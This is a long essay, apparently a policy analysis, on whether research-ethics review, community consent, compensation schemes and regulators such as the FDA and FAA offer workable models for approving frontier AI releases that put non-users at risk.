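- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- Where appropriate, the researchers give subjects further information afterwards.

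The current rule adds a condition for studies that use identifiable information. A board might well have waived consent for Facebook's study, because the change was slight and a warning would have spoiled the result. A frontier model that could help someone make a pathogen would fail the minimal-risk condition on any ordinary reading.

American rules also let doctors test emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. The researchers must first consult the community where they will run the trial. But *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) notes that the FDA expects researchers to consider what the community tells them and does not require them to comply.

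#### Gatekeepers

In a cluster trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as villages, schools or hospitals, to different treatments. The REDUCE MRSA trial, published in 2013, assigned 43 American hospitals to three methods of preventing infection in intensive care. One method was to give every patient an antiseptic wash and a nasal ointment. An ethics board waived individual consent. Bloodstream infections fell by 44% in the hospitals that treated everyone.

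Someone with authority over a group, called a gatekeeper, often decides whether the group takes part in a trial. A hospital's managers, for example, can refuse, and the researchers must accept their decision. The *Ottawa Statement*, international guidance on cluster trials from 2012, says that a gatekeeper's permission does not replace group members' consent where it is required.

Gatekeepers, who accept or refuse a risk on behalf of a group, could be useful for some AI systems. A head teacher could decide whether a school joins a trial of an AI tutor, and would have good reason to protect the pupils. An employer would be a much worse gatekeeper for software that monitors staff, because the employer benefits from the monitoring. Frontier models are harder still, because criminals could use them to attack people who belong to no group whose head could refuse the release.

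#### People outside the study

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with bystanders. In some HIV trials, participants stop taking their medicine so that researchers can see whether the virus comes back. If it does, a participant can infect a sexual partner. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption*, the introduction to a set of papers on the problem, refers to a case in which a partner was infected. Partners normally do not hear about the danger, and researchers cannot simply warn them because participants are owed confidentiality. Researchers do not always offer partners preventive drugs either. Partners also cannot benefit directly from a successful treatment, as participants might.

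According to Steel, US regulatory standards neither limit the risk a study may impose on non-participants nor require their consent. He cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's objection that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders. Seema Shah, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues made a similar complaint about existing oversight in *Science* in 2018, and Nir Eyal and colleagues proposed a procedure for dealing with such risks the same year. Eyal's *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* (2019) still treated what researchers owe to non-participants as unsettled, and recommended a "low-hanging fruit" approach in the meantime.

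One easy measure might be to give hospitals and software maintainers early access to a model that finds security flaws, as the American federal scheme does for its trusted partners. That would protect some bystanders without asking anyone's permission.

A panel that examined proposals to infect volunteers with Zika took a stricter view. It said researchers must reduce the risk to bystanders to "near-zero", because bystanders could neither protect themselves nor consent. A trial could conceivably meet that standard by keeping its volunteers in isolation. A frontier AI developer could rarely show that the risk to bystanders was near zero, so the same standard would probably block most new models.

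Steel rejects the idea that nobody may impose a risk without consent. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians without asking them. Steel imagines having to choose between driving, which might kill a pedestrian, and staying at home, where his floor might collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour each had a veto, he could do neither. A reviewer of a model that finds security flaws faces a similar choice. Releasing the model may help someone attack one hospital, while withholding it may leave another hospital with a flaw that the model would have helped fix.

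This is a good argument against requiring everyone's consent, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide alone, because drivers follow traffic laws that somebody else made.

### Substitutes for consent

Engineering ethicists began looking for a substitute for individual consent in the 1980s. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that if nobody can identify the people at risk, a company should publish the relevant information widely and seek consent from a group that represents them. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous, which would let a single member block a valuable technology. If a majority were enough, the people who voted against the technology would not have consented.

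Van de Poel therefore replaces consent with a broader set of conditions. Those responsible should contain the risks, scale up gradually, watch for harm, and be willing to stop. They should inform the people exposed and let them influence the experiment. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. That body's refusal would bind a developer if the law gave it that power.

One of these conditions rules out the common practice of releasing AI models for people to download. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, observes that calling something an experiment implies that people can stop it, adjust it or withdraw from it. A developer can do this with a model on its own servers, but not with one that people have downloaded.

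Mollen doubts that researchers can apply the usual protections outside the laboratory. If they do not know who is exposed, they cannot ask for consent, explain the study afterwards or compensate those they harm. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara from 1960 to 1966 and offered compensation only in 2010, when many victims had died or were hard to identify. AI developers would have similar trouble finding everyone who lost money to a fraudster using their model.

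Consent is easier to obtain in some settings than in others. Facebook knew exactly which accounts it was manipulating, so it could have asked those users first. Mollen quotes Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi's reply to researchers who say consent is impractical: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." A chatbot company could likewise ask its users before testing a more emotionally engaging personality on them. Mary Gray gives a smaller example in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The creators of ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 sign-language videos for training AI, obtained the signers' consent and let them withdraw their videos at any time.

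To protect bystanders, Mollen wants new ethical rules and outside oversight for real-world tests, and he suggests that governments could set conditions for the use of public spaces. Governments could then refuse to allow a test, but he doesn't say which tests should need permission or on what grounds a government could withhold it.

Millar and Heppner propose three principles for tests in public, including informed consent. Another comes from medicine, where researchers must not deprive patients of the best proven treatment in order to test a new one. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system before the crash that killed Herzberg, and an insurance researcher thought the system might have saved her. This principle would have required Uber to keep it working. The principle is valuable because it protects people who know nothing about the test. An AI developer could follow it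 by giving a new model safeguards at least as strong as those of the model it replaces.

Millar and Heppner's remaining principle is thorough reporting of harm, perhaps with a rule that testing must stop if harm reaches a level agreed in advance. Users could opt out, but bystanders could not. Millar and Heppner leave open whether companies would follow the principles voluntarily or be required to by law, so companies might not have to honor a refusal.

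### Asking the community

Some biologists and ethicists want a whole community to authorise experiments that affect it. The idea is most developed for genetically modified mosquitoes, which fly freely. In November 2016, the Florida Keys held two non-binding votes on a trial of mosquitoes engineered so that their offspring die young. About 58% of voters in the county approved, but about 65% of those in Key Haven, the neighbourhood chosen for the trial, opposed it. The local mosquito control board moved the trial elsewhere in the Keys, where releases began in 2021.

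Key Haven's refusal stopped the trial there, even though the refusal had no legal force. But the result depended on who counted as the community. If only the countywide vote had mattered, the trial could have gone ahead in a neighbourhood that didn't want it.

A government may also override a community's agreement. The research group Target Malaria got the agreement of the village of Bana in Burkina Faso before releasing modified mosquitoes there in 2019. It hoped eventually to use gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population. In August 2025, the country's military government ordered the project to stop.

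Mosquitoes have a limited range, so officials can draw a rough boundary around the people affected, as in Key Haven. Linnet Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that generative AI is an experiment on society as a whole, and that we can no longer assume experiments affect only one visible group. No local boundary would contain the effects of a frontier model. A town could refuse to let its schools use the model, but it could not stop a fraudster in another country from using it to target residents.

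### Permission from an elected government

Steel thinks that communities in democracies have usually given their permission already. Citizens elect the governments that make the rules for research, so researchers who follow those rules act with the community's consent. Public consultation can make a decision more democratic, especially where institutions work badly, but a legitimate decision doesn't always need it. In thoroughly illegitimate states, he thinks researchers may have to seek the community's consent directly, though proceeding without that consent can sometimes be legitimate.

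Of these substitutes for consent, an elected government has the clearest power to refuse the risk on behalf of both users and bystanders, and to enforce its refusal. It doesn't need to identify each person at risk, and it can overrule a minority without claiming that the minority agreed.

Steel's argument works less well for AI than for medicine. Legislatures have written detailed rules for drug trials, but the US Congress has never decided who may release a frontier model. The legality of a release is therefore weak evidence that the public has approved the risk. Voters also cannot judge decisions they cannot see, and the White House has not published its framework for reviewing models.

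National borders are a more serious obstacle. An American government can accept a risk on behalf of Americans, but people in Kenya or Brazil did not elect it and may be just as exposed. Their own governments could ban sales of the model, but that would not protect them from someone who used it abroad to make a pathogen. They would need an international agreement that gave their governments some say in the release.

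### Would public support be enough?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories wanted the ban to stay until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably. The short statement did not define strong public buy-in or specify who would decide when there was enough of it.

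The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. An organisation that campaigns for a ban commissioned the poll, so the wording deserves some caution. But in a Pew Research Center survey published that year, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

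Polls like these cannot replace consent. Respondents give an opinion on AI in general, often after a few seconds' thought, and know nothing about the model a company will release next year. Nobody has to act on their answers, and respondents cannot withdraw their support if the model proves dangerous. A poll showing 90% support would not mean that the other 10% had agreed to the risk, or that anyone outside the country polled had.

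Polls are better evidence of whether a government that claims to decide for the public is doing what the public wants. The 2025 results suggest that most Americans wanted considerably more caution than federal law required of AI companies.

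## Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit?

A government that accepts a risk on the public's behalf still has to decide how to count the people who gain and the people who lose. Research review offers limited help because it was developed for a simpler arrangement. In an early drug trial, fifty healthy volunteers may take a compound that will do nothing for them, so that future patients can benefit if it works. The danger is that researchers will pick people who cannot easily refuse. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* describes the theologian Hans Jonas's view that a pure standard of social utility would favour preying on manipulable or captive populations, because that is the fastest way to finish risky research. A review board's job is to prevent this. It knows roughly who the subjects will be and can protect all of them by rejecting the study.

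Review boards have the most trouble with subjects who bear the risk, gain nothing and cannot consent. *Does benefit justify research with children?* (Binik, 2017) gives the example of repeatedly sampling the bone marrow of children with leukaemia, which might help later patients but not those children. Some ethicists have argued that the children do benefit, for instance by learning altruism. Binik disagrees, partly because babies are too young to learn this. She also cites Broström and Johansson, who say that researchers must show a benefit to be significantly likely, not merely possible. Reviewers could apply the same test when an AI developer claims that bystanders will eventually gain from faster medical research.

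### How deployment differs

A chatbot's users both bear its risks and benefit from it. For example, a blind man may use a model to read his post and also lose money to a fraudster who uses the same model. A reviewer who blocks the model's release protects him from that fraud but also denies him help with reading. By contrast, when a board turns down a drug trial on healthy volunteers, the volunteers lose little except perhaps a fee.

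Every reviewer would also be exposed to the risks. Members of a hospital board seldom take the drug under review, but members of an AI board would probably use the models and could also be harmed by them. The Common Rule excludes members with a conflicting interest, which would disqualify everyone if "interest" included being a user or a possible victim. A rule against financial interests would still work, but it would not correct for another likely bias: reviewers would probably be well-paid professionals, who may gain more from AI than people whose jobs it threatens.

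Among people who do not use the system, risk and benefit are distributed in the opposite way from research. A few founders and investors gain enormously, while the risk falls on a great many people whom nobody selected or can list. Some of them are not born yet, since if someone used a model to engineer a pathogen, it might still be killing people in fifty years.

Medicine has a smaller version of this gap, because review boards leave out the risk that vaccine trials pose to bystanders. In the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Seema Shah and her co-authors propose that the agencies that fund these trials take the lead in managing that risk.

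The old worry about using people as a means to an end also applies poorly to bystanders. A trial needs its subjects, whereas an AI developer would be happy for its model never to affect bystanders. Many philosophers think harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means. If they are right, bystanders have a weaker claim to a veto than trial subjects do, but someone still has to take their losses into account.

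### A release that most people lose from

Suppose one million users each gain 10 units from a release and five million non-users each lose an expected 1 unit. The total gain is 10 million units and the total expected loss is 5 million, so the release has a net benefit of 5 million units even though five-sixths of the people affected are worse off.

An institutional review board with authority over the release would probably approve it, because the board would treat only the users as subjects, and each of the million users gains 10. If it also counted the five million non-users as subjects, it would need their consent unless it judged their risk to be minimal. Getting consent from that many people is impossible, so the decision would depend on whether the board judged the risk to be minimal.

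A cost-benefit regulator would also approve the release, as long as the expected cost to each non-user stayed below 2 units. Economists often defend this approach with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Users could do so here, because 5 units from each of them would cover every non-user's expected loss.

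A contractualist would ask whether the release can be justified to each person separately. In T. M. Scanlon's version of this theory, an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two limits on what counts as a reasonable rejection:

- People may object only on behalf of a single person in a given position, so they cannot add their complaints together.
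- Nobody may reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. His death is far worse than any one person's discomfort, and the ten million cannot add their complaints together. In the AI example, each user would lose 10 units from a ban and each non-user would lose only 1 from the release, so the contractualist seems to permit the release even though the losers outnumber the winners.

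### What an expected loss can hide

An expected loss of 1 unit per non-user could mean that each of them suffers a small nuisance, or that each has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units, say through a crippling injury. In the second case, we should expect about five victims among five million non-users, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is over 99%.

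Contractualists disagree about how to treat these victims. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the *ex ante* view, on which people's complaints depend on their prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. Each non-user can then complain only about a remote risk. On the *ex post* view, we already know that somebody will almost certainly suffer the injury, so that person has a complaint of the full million, even though nobody can yet say who.

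Endörfer discusses a case with the same structure, in which air travel benefits passengers but exposes people under the flight paths to a small risk from falling debris. The ex ante view permits air travel, but the ex post view seems to forbid it.

| How the non-users' loss might fall | Cost-benefit regulator | Ex ante contractualist | Ex post contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses 1 unit for certain | Approves | Permits | Permits |
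| About five people, whom nobody can name, lose a million units each | Approves | Permits | Forbids, at least without compensation |
| There is a one-in-a-million chance that all five million lose a million units each | Approves | Permits | Probably permits |

Ex post contractualism, the stricter form of the theory, may not protect people from an AI catastrophe. Endörfer counts a complaint at full weight only when the harm is foreseeable, which he takes to mean that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer it. Below that threshold, he says, even an ex post contractualist might discount the harm by its unlikelihood, though philosophers disagree about how. The theory could then forbid a release that will injure five people but permit one that has a small chance of ruining five million lives.

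### Objections to each theory

Adding up gains and losses lets trivial benefits to many people outweigh disaster for a few. If a billion users each gained a hundredth of a unit, their total gain of 10 million units would outweigh five ruined lives, each counted as a loss of a million units. Binik reports that two philosophers of risk, Hayenhjelm and Wolff, object that consequentialism is too permissive for this reason.

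Governments can hardly avoid weighing total gains against total losses. Bognar argues in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods* against replacing cost-benefit analysis with contractualism for decisions such as lockdowns. A regulator can also make the analysis fairer by giving extra weight to the losses of people who get nothing in return. In the example, if each unit that a non-user loses counts as two, the weighted losses equal the gains. Defenders of aggregation sometimes add that each person's gains and losses even out over many decisions, which is plausible for people who use some AI products but not for those who use none.

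The ex ante view has trouble when victims can be identified in advance. If a test reveals which five non-users the release will injure, each of them faces a certain loss of a million units, and the release becomes impermissible even though it will do the same damage as before. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger considers this priority for identified people troubling and disputes Frick's argument for it. In AI policy, this priority would also reward ignorance, because a developer that never investigated who might be hurt could justify a release more easily than one that did.

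Endörfer also raises an objection he calls callousness. He describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, so somebody was bound to have an injury like Jeb's. If Jeb can complain only about the risk he faced beforehand, then under the theory his compensation is discounted by how unlikely the accident was, and he gets 1 unit for an arm worth a million.

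A defender of the ex ante view could answer that almost anyone, asked in advance, would rather have insurance against losing a million units than one unit in cash. This seems a good answer as long as money can make up for the loss. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, who also takes the ex ante view, would permit air travel only if airlines take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation.

Critics of the ex post view say it would prohibit ordinary life. Elizabeth Ashford points out that many everyday activities carry a remote risk of severe harm to people who gain nothing from them. Endörfer replies that the view is less prohibitive than it looks, because it concerns harms that are foreseeable across a whole population, and because compensation can make many of them acceptable. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a middle position that counts both the harms people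 suffer and the risks they have to live with.

Sven Ove Hansson considers each risk as part of the whole pattern of risks that people impose on one another. In *The Ethics of Risk*, he argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can give way in a fair exchange. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Hansson also wants people to have equal influence over the arrangement. The AI release fails this standard because the non-users get nothing from it and have no say.

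One difficulty is deciding which benefits and risks to count in the exchange. A developer could say that non-users benefit from technology in general, so it is fair for them to bear some risk from this release. That reasoning would justify almost any imposition. Hansson's demand for justice and influence partly answers this, because people with a real say can reject a bad bargain, however the developer describes it. It does not help future people, who can neither bargain with us nor put us at risk in return.

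### Compensation and benefit-sharing

In the example with five victims, a levy of 5 units on each user would raise 5 million. The government could share it out in advance, giving every non-user 1 unit. That would match their expected loss, but the five victims would each still be 999,999 units short. The government could instead wait and pay each victim 1 million. Both schemes cost the same and leave each user with 5 units.

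The second scheme is clearly better for the people who get hurt. It also comes close to a principle Endörfer takes from Yunmeng Cai, that a risk is permissible only if compensation is guaranteed to reasonably reduce the victims' harm.

Ordinary liability law does not guarantee compensation for people harmed by AI. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster may never learn that he used AI, let alone whose model it was. The United States handles a similar problem with vaccines through a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that pays for certain injuries without proof of fault. Developers could pay a levy into a fund for AI harms, but its administrators would still have to decide which frauds qualify, and money cannot compensate people who have died.

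Compensation also fails in a catastrophe. If all five million non-users lost a million units each, compensating them would take 5 trillion units, while users would have gained only 10 million in total. A promise to pay that much would be worthless, so the promise cannot make the risk acceptable. Whether the threat of liability makes developers more careful beforehand is a separate question.

Benefit-sharing does more for people who live with a risk that never materialises. If the government raised 7.5 million units and gave each non-user 1.5, each user would have 2.5 left, and everybody would expect to come out ahead. Alaska similarly pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. An AI dividend would be harder to arrange fairly because people in other countries would share the risk but probably wouldn't receive the payments. A government could save part of the money for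 future generations, but it would have to guess what they had lost.

### Seats for affected groups

Medical researchers often consult the communities they work in, but how much power they give those communities varies widely. Steel describes a scale from a medical handbook that runs from academics or agencies deciding on the community's behalf to sharing leadership with it. International guidelines mostly stop short of shared leadership. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, for example, do not let communities make demands that would compromise a study's scientific value, and they advise researchers and communities to agree in advance on who will have the final say.

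An AI board would need to settle that too, along with how many seats each group gets. If it allotted seats by population, the non-users in the example would hold five-sixths of the votes and could block a release that, with a levy, might have left everyone better off. If it gave them only one seat in six, they would lose every vote. Representatives would probably be most useful in negotiating terms, such as the size of the levy or the safeguards against fraud. Someone could also represent future people, but those people could not dismiss her if she did it badly.

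### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has a board that reviews harm to people outside the study. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who include its founders, describe it in *ESR*. Since 2020, researchers who want money from a large AI grant programme at the university have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive it:

1. Applicants submit a short statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say how their design will reduce them.
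2. The programme selects the proposals it would like to fund on their merits.
3. At least two academics, usually from different fields, comment on each of these and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond or change their plans.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the funding programme takes the final decision.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all the large ones and 10 of the small ones for further work, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. They most often raised harm to particular groups, which they noted for 11 projects, while applicants had noted it for 7.

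One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. The panel asked how the design would address surveillance by oppressive employers and governments. The researchers eventually promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper they published. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from buying a version without the protections.

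The board has since reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. Reviews identified bias as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. One project's algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic could also have helped someone design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted officials and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned for more help, which led the board to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. A board that can consider long-range effects can therefore find dangers that other boards are instructed to disregard under the Common Rule.

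It is less clear how much the review changes. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again. But only four of the sixteen researchers interviewed could name a concrete change. The study had no comparison group, and a few people had applied to the programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to it. The survey did not include anyone who might be harmed. The panel members were all Stanford academics, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

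The Stanford panel's review considers possible benefits, but one medical researcher complained that it had not helped in deciding whether the positives outweighed the negatives. A board reviewing a commercial release would have to make that judgment itself. It would also be judging a finished model, whereas the Stanford panel reads research plans that can still be changed easily.

Stanford's board has leverage because academics need grants, which averaged roughly $400,000 per proposal. A company with its own revenue could ignore such a board. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that businesses could require a similar review before approving new staff, and requiring it before allocating computing power for training would give the reviewers even more leverage. But the managers who allocate staff and computing power are often the people who want the release, and they could drop the requirement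 whenever it got in their way.

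## How well do existing approval bodies work?

Research ethics boards have reviewed American studies since the 1970s, but nobody has shown how many people the boards have protected. The evidence on drug and aircraft regulators is better, mainly because dangerous drugs and airliner crashes leave records.

### Research ethics boards

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections, the two agencies that oversee the boards, had assessed how well the boards protect research subjects. Measuring this would be hard because the harms a board prevents don't appear in the data. Hospitals, sponsors and investigators also protect subjects, so a safe study might have been safe without the board.

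Academic research has not established how well ethics review boards work. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of the sixteen defined either term measurably. About three-quarters of the 198 examined administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

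Consistency is easier to measure, and boards do badly on it. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of American boards and found that boards apply the same regulations differently and reach different decisions. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Some variation is defensible because boards are supposed to know their local patients, but when one board exempts a study from review and another rejects it as too risky, at least one of them has made a serious mistake.

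*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews. In half of the reviews, they did not compare risks with benefits, although this is one of the Common Rule's criteria for approval. Comparing risks with benefits requires some grasp of the science, whereas a panel can find fault with a consent form just by reading it. Reviewers of a frontier model would be similarly tempted to correct the developer's paperwork instead of comparing the model's risks with its benefits.

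Adding outsiders to a review board may not help much. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence about which mix of members makes a board effective. Non-scientists on boards tend to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. Several of the studies reviewed also found that boards struggled with unfamiliar or fast-moving fields, including data science.

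#### Inspections and commercial boards

Federal agencies rarely inspect institutional review boards. GAO found that the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, enough to reach about 13% of the organisations that run boards. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven, less than 1% of those it oversees.

The two agencies' inspections also had very different results. Only 4% of the FDA's inspections led to official action, most often over inadequate minutes or missing written procedures. The other office completed just 29 routine inspections in the period and found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of them. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the FDA also has a milder category for objectionable practices that don't justify official action. But FDA inspections are also less thorough. They sample at most three studies, while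 the other office sends eight to ten people who examine 30 to 50, so it probably finds problems that the FDA misses.

Independent boards, which are not part of a research institution, reviewed 25% of studies of investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Many are businesses, and private equity firms have merged some of them into two large groups, WCG and Advarra. Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards attached to institutions. Independent boards may simply be more efficient, because they often meet several times a week and can pay their members. They may also approve studies quickly to keep customers, since a sponsor who dislikes one board can take its next study to another.

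In 2009 GAO reported that its investigators had contacted three independent boards about a study of a fictitious medical device, and one board approved the study. That board later closed. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and the test included no university boards for comparison. More recently, the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years, according to GAO's later update.

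The other office has become weaker. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says that it fell to about 10 employees in 2025, compared with about 40 at full staffing. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* reports that the office also lost its director and that the health department dissolved its advisory committee. That committee had recommended ways to measure whether boards are effective. The department also consulted other experts but adopted no new measure.

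The evidence that boards delay research is also weaker than researchers' complaints suggest. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that boards were likely to burden research only when several local boards reviewed the same study. Since 2020 the health department has required most multi-site studies it funds to use a single board. This prevents the contradictory verdicts that Green received, but it also means that one careless board can put subjects at risk at every site. A national reviewer for AI would involve the same trade-off.

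### Drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA gets its influence from combining mandatory tests with the power to refuse approval. Companies need the test results to get a drug approved, so the agency can tell them how to run the trials. Patents also make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a company with a very successful product depends on the agency's future decisions and wants a reputation for honest work. Frontier AI developers replace their models so often that they should care about a regulator's goodwill at least as much.

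Companies are less reliable about completing research once they have approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research and had submitted results on another 8 for the agency to review. Some of the remaining studies may have needed more than five years, but these companies had finished the large trials required before approval. The unfinished trials under the FDA's accelerated procedure fit the same pattern.

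Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA knows which molecule it is regulating, which company is responsible for it, and that a trial is taking place. Its approval process depends on this knowledge. A drug company can hardly conceal a trial that involves hospitals, outside statisticians and hundreds of patients, but an AI developer can test a model privately a hundred times and submit only the ten best results. An AI regulator would therefore need developers to register important tests before running them, or would have to run its own.

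#### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its human drug programme. The AI Now Institute accepts that the fees keep the programme properly staffed, but objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay them. The institute thinks this gives the industry leverage over its regulator.

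The FDA's review deadlines may affect drug safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, and more likely to receive the agency's most serious warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and the difference may arise because difficult applications take longer to review. However, a later analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. If reviewers approve applications because time is running out, letting them publicly request a short extension would be safer.

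Patients press for approval too. In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after patient groups had campaigned for it. Ten of the agency's eleven outside advisers had voted that the main favourable trial did not show the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

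The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence when the FDA has not been rigorous enough, and in this case the insurer provided much of that defence. AI has few similar safeguards. Business insurers might refuse to cover a company that uses a risky model, but people can use a chatbot without a prescription or an insurer's approval.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Two aircraft crashed this way, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

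Boeing employees had made many of the safety findings on the FAA's behalf. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in its final report in 2020 that key FAA officials had not known about the change. Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, but the Indonesian and Ethiopian crews, confused by other alarms, could not do so.

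Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The House committee also found that in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

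The FAA's own judgement was poor after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, two days after China did.

American passenger airlines had nevertheless gone eight years without a fatal crash under the same system of delegation when the MAX entered service. Delegation seems to work tolerably for familiar parts, where engineers have decades of experience and everyone knows what to check. It failed on a new automated system that the manufacturer wanted people to regard as minor. Almost everything important in a frontier model is similarly new.

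In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company engineer who acts on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with those engineers. It also restricted the FAA from delegating approval of new critical features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions behind them. The auditors that AI companies are to hire under the White House accord have no comparable published protection. The MCAS case also suggests that anyone who relies on a developer's own tests should require the developer to repeat its safety analysis if it later makes the model more capable, and should have outsiders check the assumptions about how people will respond when the model fails.

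### AI medical devices

The FDA already authorises AI products that are medical devices. Its public list contained more than 1,200 by July 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Typical examples mark a possible stroke on a scan or measure the heart in an ultrasound image.

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through a procedure much less demanding than drug approval. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually through bench tests and comparisons on stored images. The older device may itself have entered the market by comparison with a still older one. After a series of such comparisons, the newest device may have little in common with anything tested on patients.

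Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices and found a clinical performance study reported for 505 (56%). Only 41 of those studies followed patients forward in time, and 12 were randomised. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women. Some companies may have done research that the summaries leave out, and a program that measures the width of an artery hardly needs a randomised trial. But a study on stored scans cannot show whether the software improves doctors' decisions, or whether doctors lose skills by relying on it.

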